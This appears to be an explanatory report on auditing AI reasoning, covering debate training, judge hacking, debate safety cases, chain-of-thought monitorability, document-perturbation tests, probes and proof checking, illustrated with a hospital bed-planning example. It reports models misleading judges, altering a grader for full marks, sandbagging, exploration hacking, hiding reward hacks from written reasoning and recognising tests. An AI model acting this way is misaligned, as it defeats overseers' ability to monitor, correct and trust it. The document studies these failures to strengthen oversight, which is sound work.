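A critic can learn to mislead the judge into rejecting most right answers, yet the proposer can still have a reason to give them. Suppose the judge originally accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers are still six times as likely as wrong ones to earn the proposer a reward.

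If the same rates applied to assumptions, an auditor would learn much from such a judge's verdict only when an assumption survived. The chance that the assumption was true would rise from 50% to 86% if it survived, but fall only to 42% if it failed, because the judge would also reject most true assumptions.

The two experiments differ in ways that make them hard to compare. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of their problems, and the judge could already recognise most right answers. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left it room to improve. So some of the rise in accuracy may reflect the model learning to work within a tight limit.

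Easy problems may also encourage a critic to cheat. If 90% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win only one debate in ten and has to mislead the judge to win more. In Google DeepMind's runs, between a quarter and a third of solutions were wrong, so the critic could win more often by finding real mistakes. The critic also had a word limit. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them kept the judge from being misled.

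### Selecting arguments instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-n. The model writes many solutions, the judge scores them, and the experimenters keep the best of n. If a solution ranks r out of N, with the highest score ranked N, best-of-n chooses it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the choice were random. Applying the same method separately to critiques and rebuttals showed how much each part of the debate contributed. One question still took about 52,500 calls to the debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cost about $500.

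Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques as well made no detectable difference. Rebuttals helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

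These results appear to conflict with some of Google DeepMind's. Arcadia Alignment got almost all of the benefit from a critic that never improved. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

A likely explanation is that best-of-n can only choose among arguments that a model already produces. If a trick appears in one argument out of 10,000, only about 0.1% of sets of ten contain it. In the simple model of training at the start of this section, the same trick would appear in 79% of arguments after seven rounds. A fixed critic may be good enough against a proposer that has not had time to find the critic's weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment's main tests also used only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit from a better critic. Its experiments are more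 useful for discarding bad debate designs before training than for showing that a design will still work after training.

### What makes a judge easy to fool

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether this gap itself matters or only the judge's quality. Wang trained two small Qwen models on school arithmetic against various judges, with no critic. The table gives the results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) with three judges from its own family.

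| Judge's parameters | Chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one, before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 45% → 99% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 27% → 86% |
| 7 billion | 89% | 16% → 47% |

Judges that were better at recognising right answers before training were fooled less by the end. A judge's advantage over the model predicted this less well. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger advantage over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, yet it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner.

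With only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not fully separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they supervised, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that judges will be less capable than the models. Still, the results suggest testing a judge's accuracy before training, instead of trusting it because it is more capable than the model.

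Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. A critic could point out an error like this in a few words, which may be why adding a critic helps so much.

Google DeepMind's runs suggest why hacking can spread quickly. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the model learned to please the judge faster, and this carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They attribute this to a judge tending to have the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics. A model that learns to get an unsupported assumption past a judge in one subject could probably do it in others.

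### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training for safety. It does this through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system they consider is an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated data centre and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The argument has four key claims.

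| Key claim | What debate training must deliver | Evidence from the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to debate well | Play close to the best possible, with no much better strategy left untried | Some signs that play settles down, none that it is the best possible |
| Models that debate well are rarely wrong | Verdicts that match a full examination of the arguments, and judges with few systematic errors | Most of the experiments, with mixed results |
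| Errors stay rare once the agent is in use | Continued training on debates about its actual work | None |
| Rare errors cannot add up to a disaster | An error rate low enough for the setting | No direct evidence |

For the first claim, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training, and critics until about 25%. After that, neither side clearly improved, and they did not cycle through the same strategies. This is evidence that learning had levelled off, though not necessarily at the best strategy. The critic's success when it trained on correct answers suggests that it could have done better.

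The second claim compares debate with an imaginary process in which people examine every possible argument and counterargument. Nobody could run this process in practice, but a good debate should reach the same conclusion by following one line of argument. This requires solving the problem of obfuscated arguments and having judges whose systematic errors are small. The training runs show that models will find and exploit such errors, and that a critic can limit the damage or add to it. Buhl and colleagues also warn that prover-estimator debate, their main example, lacks cross-examination. A debater could therefore use "independent" in different senses in different parts of an argument.

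Buhl and colleagues define an honest system as one that gives correct answers, so a system that reached correct answers from false assumptions would count as honest. Their safety case could succeed even if the agent's explanations were often wrong.

The third claim depends on continuing to hold debates and update the model while the agent works. Google DeepMind's approach instead keeps only the proposer's first answer after training. None of the 2026 experiments tested whether a model stays accurate when its work changes.

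The fourth claim depends partly on how many wrong actions the agent takes. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate takes about ten wrong ones. If sabotage requires 50, ten are too few even if all of them are deliberate, but a 5% error rate would be enough. The argument fails in settings where one bad action could be disastrous. At its best, the proposer in Google DeepMind's debates still got about a quarter of the mathematics problems wrong. Most of those errors were probably honest failures on hard problems, but they still count toward the error rate in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues do not think current methods can support a strong argument of this kind.

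### Arguments that a model avoids

Training can reward an argument only if the model makes it. Suppose a critic model could win 90% of debates by pointing out that hospital patients arrive in clusters, but it does so only once in 10,000 debates. In 1,000 training debates, there is less than a 10% chance that the objection comes up at all. Training would probably never make it more common, and the critic's win rate would look stable, as if the critic could not improve.

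A model might do this by accident or on purpose. Deliberately avoiding behaviour that training would reward is called *exploration hacking*, and Buhl and colleagues consider it a major gap in their safety case. Early experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that weaker judges and longer debates can slow a model's return to correct answers after it starts out giving wrong ones. Google DeepMind's tests, in which proposers were told to misbehave, are only partly reassuring. Training could correct those proposers because they sometimes gave right answers anyway, whereas a model determined to resist would try never to do so.

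Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missing arguments. Developers could hold the proposer fixed and train the critic further, to see whether it finds new attacks. They could also collect many arguments from a model they trust and check whether any would have won more often. Arcadia Alignment's method could help with this, but sampling from the suspect model itself would miss any objection it always avoids. A trusted model might identify clustering on its own, unless it has the same blind spot or is too weak to detect the problem. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods for examining what happens inside the model.

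## Debate compared with other ways of auditing a model's reasoning

A debate gives the judge arguments to weigh, but an auditor of the hospital's plan could use other evidence. The auditor could read what the model wrote before it recommended 24 beds, rerun it with changed documents, or examine its internal activity. A proof program could check the calculation, and a clerk could count patients. Some of these methods can show whether the model relied on the assumption that patients arrive independently, which a debate about the finished plan cannot show. Others test whether that assumption is true, or good enough for the hospital's purpose.

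### Reading the written reasoning

Most leading models write out a chain of thought before they answer. If the auditor finds the sentence "Last year's plan has 24 beds, so I need a calculation that gives 24" there, the assumption of independence probably played no part in the answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how well monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving.

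Models now do much of this reading, because the transcripts are too long for people. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested model auditors on logs that people had already labelled. The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do) while wrongly flagging 5% of innocent logs. Every auditor caught a log in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it had altered a grader to give every submission full marks. Researchers had typically produced the sandbagging, which was harder to find, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then cutting that instruction out of the reasoning.

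False alarms matter more when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. The auditors would flag 80 of them along with 495 innocent logs, so only 14% of the flags would be right. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors more useful for measuring how common a behaviour is than for catching every case. With these error rates,

true share = (flagged share − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05)

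so 575 flags in 10,000 logs imply that about 1% contain sandbagging, even though nobody knows which ones.

A model auditor may also accept too much of what it reads. The evaluation group METR used models to read about 1,300 transcripts from a swarm of AI agents involved in a hack. It warned that one of these auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Much like a judge in a consultancy, the auditor had only one side's account.

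Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the report behind AISI's post, conclude that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, GPT-6 Astra wrote no steps when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

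A hospital planner with a calculator could work out the figure of 24 beds in well under 40 minutes, so a model like GPT-6 Astra could probably do it without writing anything. If the model's written reasoning contains no calculation, the auditor cannot tell whether it calculated silently, copied the figure or guessed.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling their written reasoning. By December, AISI found that recent models were better at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both trends to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better before further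 training also reason better without writing out their steps, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write.

Monitoring still has some value, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors tend to do better when the model writes more. But copying a number from an old plan takes almost no reasoning, so it is one of the harder things for a monitor to catch.

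### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Developers might try to discourage shortcuts by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes the effect of such pressure in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

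If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the written reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen slightly fewer hacks even though the total had increased.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about hacking, though it is only one comparison between small runs.

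The change also affects how much an auditor can infer from finding nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model took a shortcut, and that a model that didn't take one never mentions one. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the auditor should lower that estimate to 10% at the start of Google's run, but only to 27% at the end.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, meaning the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to recommend 24 or 28 beds, reasoning that always reveals which number it will recommend provides one bit of information, while reasoning that reads the same in both cases provides none.

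The method improved monitoring both in three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor and in models they had not altered. It doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without having produced it. For example, if the model invented a Poisson calculation to justify an answer of 24 beds, a reader could still predict that answer from the calculation.

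### Changing the documents and running the model again

A more direct way to find out what influenced an answer is to change one thing in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *INFERENCE-TIME-COMPUTE*, Chua and Evans (2025) add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If a model then switches to D, the cue probably influenced it, and they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue. If it doesn't, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model got its answer.

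An auditor could do the same with the hospital's documents. The table shows what three models would recommend. One calculates the number of beds, accounting for any evidence of clustering, another always uses the Poisson calculation, and the third copies last year's plan.

| Change to the documents | Adjusts for clustering | Always uses Poisson | Copies the old plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 | 24 |
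| The old plan lists 30 beds | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Average demand is 20 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Daily counts have a variance of 32 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

No single change separates all three models. If the auditor changes only the variance and the answer stays at 24, the model could be copying the old plan or assuming independence so rigidly that it ignores evidence against it. Changing the average in a separate test tells these apart. The model that relies on independence goes to 29 for the new average but stays at 24 for the new variance.

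Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the auditor needs several runs of each version. Changing the old plan's figure is also better than deleting it, because a model might copy the figure when it is there and calculate its own when it isn't, and would then recommend 24 either way.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The changes should therefore be ones that a real hospital might make, since an old plan listing 30 beds for a ward with room for only 25 would look suspicious.

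Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes turning questions about a model into programs that test it. In one example, the program gives a model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety evaluation, and measures whether the quality of its work changes. This is a research plan, so its value depends on how well a model can translate an auditor's question into the right test. If the translation is inaccurate, the test could give a reliable answer to a question the auditor didn't ask.

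None of these tests show whether patients really arrive independently.

### Looking inside the model

As a model works towards an answer, it represents its input as long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to detect something in them. A simple probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. The probe answers "yes" if the score is above zero.

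To build a probe for copied figures, researchers would need many examples in which they already knew whether the model had copied. They could get these by changing documents and rerunning the model, but any mistakes in that method would carry over to the probe. They would also have to make sure that the probe detected copying and not just the presence of an old plan, because the figure 24 will show up in the activations of any model that has read the plan, whether or not the model used the figure.

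Changing a model's activations gives better evidence than reading them that the model uses the information they carry. In *patching*, researchers run the model once with an old plan that lists 24 beds and once with one that lists 30. They then repeat the first run but replace some of its activations with those from the second. If the recommendation moves from 24 to 30, the replaced activations carried information that influenced the answer.

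If the assumption is a figure in a document, changing the document is easier than patching the model's activations. Patching is more useful when the assumption appears nowhere in the input. Researchers might find a pattern of activations that seems to represent independent arrivals, weaken it and see whether the model recommends more beds. But the pattern might represent something related, such as formal statistical language. The altered activations might also be unlike any that occur naturally, in which case the model's response would be weak evidence about its usual reasoning.

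Steinhardt asks whether a chain of thought contributes to a model's answer or rationalises one the model had already reached. He includes patching and direct changes to activations among the tests an oversight model should learn to use. These tests require access to the internals of the model being audited, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Probes may not be fully independent of the written reasoning either. In Bakker and Anwar's experiments, training models to write more informative reasoning improved both text monitors and probes. If the reasoning becomes less informative, both might get worse together.

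### Checking how a model reached a right answer

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) checked correct answers to scientific problems for what they call solution hacking, which is replacing an essential step with a shortcut such as guessing or searching. Their audit judges whether the written solution supports the answer by an acceptable method.

A panel of up to three models audited the solutions, and no model judged its own work. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. Among answers that would normally have earned credit, the share it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

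A model can take a shortcut and still give a reliable answer. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near it until it found six with the right product. Ren and colleagues classify this as a hack because it bypassed the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so multiplying the six primes together is enough to confirm the answer. An auditor who wants to know whether to trust the answer should accept it.

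In another shortcut, closer to the hospital's problem, some models silently dropped a condition stated in the question and solved a simpler problem. A model does the same thing if it reads about flu outbreaks in the hospital's records and then calculates as if patients arrive independently. The category that includes this shortcut accounted for 18.7% of hacks in physics and 14.5% in chemistry, compared with 6.7% in mathematics.

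Ren and colleagues measured the panel's accuracy by having experts with PhDs label 300 solutions without seeing the models' verdicts. The panel found 61% of the hacks that the experts confirmed, but only 44% in chemistry, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. About two thirds of the solutions it flagged were hacked, as were a fifth of those it cleared.

Ren and colleagues treat their published rates as lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it falsely reported. This is reasonable for hard problems like those the experts labelled, but the panel's error rates vary between sets of problems. If it always flagged 17% of clean solutions, it could not have flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. The 8.2% figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore be too low or too high.

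Ren and colleagues also told three of the strongest models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem they could not solve rigorously. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were correct and reached without shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts. They warn that without the option to decline, models might hide their shortcuts instead of giving them up.

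This audit can reject the reasoning even when the answer is right, so it can catch flaws that a debate about the final answer may miss. But it would pass an error-free calculation written to justify a copied figure.

### Checking the calculation with a proof program

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. For the hospital, it could check the statement "If daily demand has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 16, then it exceeds 24 on less than 3% of days". This statement is true whether or not the hospital's demand has that distribution. If arrivals cluster, the ward runs short on 7.7% of days even though the proof is correct.

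The program does require the assumption to be explicit. The proof would fail without the words "Poisson distribution", because a mean of 16 is not enough to establish the conclusion. The auditor can then ask what would follow from weaker premises.

Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, applies to any distribution with a known mean and variance:

chance of being at least t above the mean ≤ variance ÷ (variance + t²)

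With a mean of 16 and a variance of 32, the chance that 25 or more patients need a bed is at most 32 ÷ (32 + 9²), or 28%. To guarantee shortages on at most 3% of days, the hospital would need 48 beds. If demand follows a negative binomial distribution, it needs only 28. The bound requires 20 more beds because it assumes nothing about demand beyond its mean and variance, so it is probably worth finding out more about how patients arrive.

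A proof can also be about the wrong thing. If the formal statement uses one patient count a day, the proof doesn't rule out that the ward runs out of beds at noon and has spare ones by evening. Someone has to compare the statement with the ward, because the proof program cannot. The proof also doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The most direct way to test whether an assumption is useful is to try plans based on it. Suppose the hospital opens the ward with 24 beds and counts the days when demand exceeds 24. Over 90 days, it should expect about two such days if arrivals are independent and seven if they cluster.

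The hospital could decide in advance to reject the plan if there are five or more. If shortages on different days are unrelated, this rule would wrongly reject the plan about 5% of the time when arrivals are independent, and correctly reject it about 83% of the time when they cluster. Passing the test would multiply the odds that the plan is adequate by about 5.6, so a probability of 50% would rise to 85%. But an outbreak can cause shortages several days in a row, so the hospital would probably need a longer trial to be this confident.

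The hospital can't tell from a failed plan which assumption was wrong. If patients arrive independently but average demand is 18 instead of 16, the ward runs short on 6.8% of days, almost as often as it would with clustering. The hospital can test independence using the daily counts. Their variance divided by their mean should be close to 1 if patients arrive independently and the average stays the same, and close to 2 in the clustered case. With 90 days of independent arrivals, the ratio would fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 around 95% of the time.

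Counting shortages in the new ward also means that some patients go without a bed before the hospital learns that the plan is bad. The hospital could use two years of records from the old ward instead, but it would have to assume that the two wards are similar. Waiting for outcomes is unacceptable for decisions where one failure would be a disaster.

Good outcomes provide no evidence that the model used the assumption, and they apply only to the purpose tested.

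### How the methods compare in practice

Researchers have little direct evidence on which of these methods works best, because they usually test them on different tasks. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting flawed research. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on finished answers, a single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

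Adding more reviewers is another alternative to debate. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight models failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified. Their ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as those of two or three human reviewers would have.

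Reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to human assessments. When nine models used AI reviews to decide whether to accept submissions, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of them, compared with 5.8% when they used human reviews. Conferences also make mistakes, so the models may have been right about some of these submissions. Weaknesses that the AI reviews missed are more worrying for an auditor, because a debate cannot test an assumption that no model mentions.

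*Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears. A coin toss scores 0.25 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Method and task | Bad cases caught | Good cases cleared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for sandbagging (Hall and Thompson) | 80% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Debate about programs, strongest pair (Elasky and colleagues) | 67% | 95% | 0.64 |
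| Checking solutions for shortcuts (Ren and colleagues) | 61% | 83% | 0.51 |

These scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and models differed. Sandbagging, for example, may be easier to recognise than a subtle shortcut in chemistry. For a fair comparison, researchers would plant false assumptions in half of a set of plans and test every method on the whole set with the same budget. They would also need to record whether each method identified the false assumption or only rejected the plan.

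### Combining methods

Debate may be most useful for deciding what to test. The hospital cannot check every premise at once, so one debater might propose checking average demand and the other checking whether arrivals are independent. The hospital needs 26 beds if the average is really 18, and 28 if arrivals cluster. The judge should therefore choose to check independence unless the average is much more doubtful.

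Before anyone looks at the records, the debaters could agree that a variance-to-mean ratio above 1.3 over 90 days will count as evidence against independent arrivals. The judge then has to decide only whether independence is worth testing, not whether it holds. A mistake would waste a test, whereas a wrong verdict on independence could leave the ward short of beds for years. The debaters could afterwards argue about what can't be determined from the data, such as whether a seasonal change explains the result.

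An auditor can read the written reasoning for clues about which documents to change. If the model mentions last year's plan, the auditor can change the figure in it and see whether the recommendation changes too. This takes much less work than altering every document, and it doesn't require the auditor to believe what the model wrote. If the reasoning contains no clues, the auditor could ask critics where the figure might have come from.

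The hospital can use a proof program to rule out arithmetic mistakes in the calculation, and can test its premises against patient records. The judge then has fewer questions to decide, though they may be the hardest ones, such as whether next year will resemble the last two.

Combining methods helps less if they rely on the same text, because a convincing but wrong calculation can fool both a step-by-step audit and a debate. It is better to combine either one with a test that changes the old plan and reruns the model, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the calculation is.

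The table compares what each method can show about independent arrivals.

| Method | What the auditor observes | What it can show | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Arguments from both sides | Whether the assumption is true or useful | A capable critic and a judge who is right about the disputed point | Both sides overlook clustering, or the judge wrongly believes that strangers always arrive independently |
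| Reading the reasoning | The chain of thought | Sometimes, whether the model used it | A model that writes down the reasoning that matters | The model copies 24 without mentioning it |
| Changing the documents | Answers before and after a change | Whether the model used it | Repeated runs and realistic changes | The model has another route to 24, or recognises the test |
| Examining activations | Numbers inside the model | Whether the model used it | Access to the model's internals | A probe detects information that the model did not use |
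| Checking the steps | The written solution | Whether the solution justifies it | Clear standards for acceptable methods | The model copies 24 and then writes a clean calculation |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement and its proof | What follows if it is true | A precise description of the problem | The statement does not match the real ward |
| Comparing outcomes | Shortages and daily patient counts | Whether it is useful and, with daily counts, whether it is true | Time, good records and failures that the hospital can afford | There are too few data, or a change in average demand looks like clustering |
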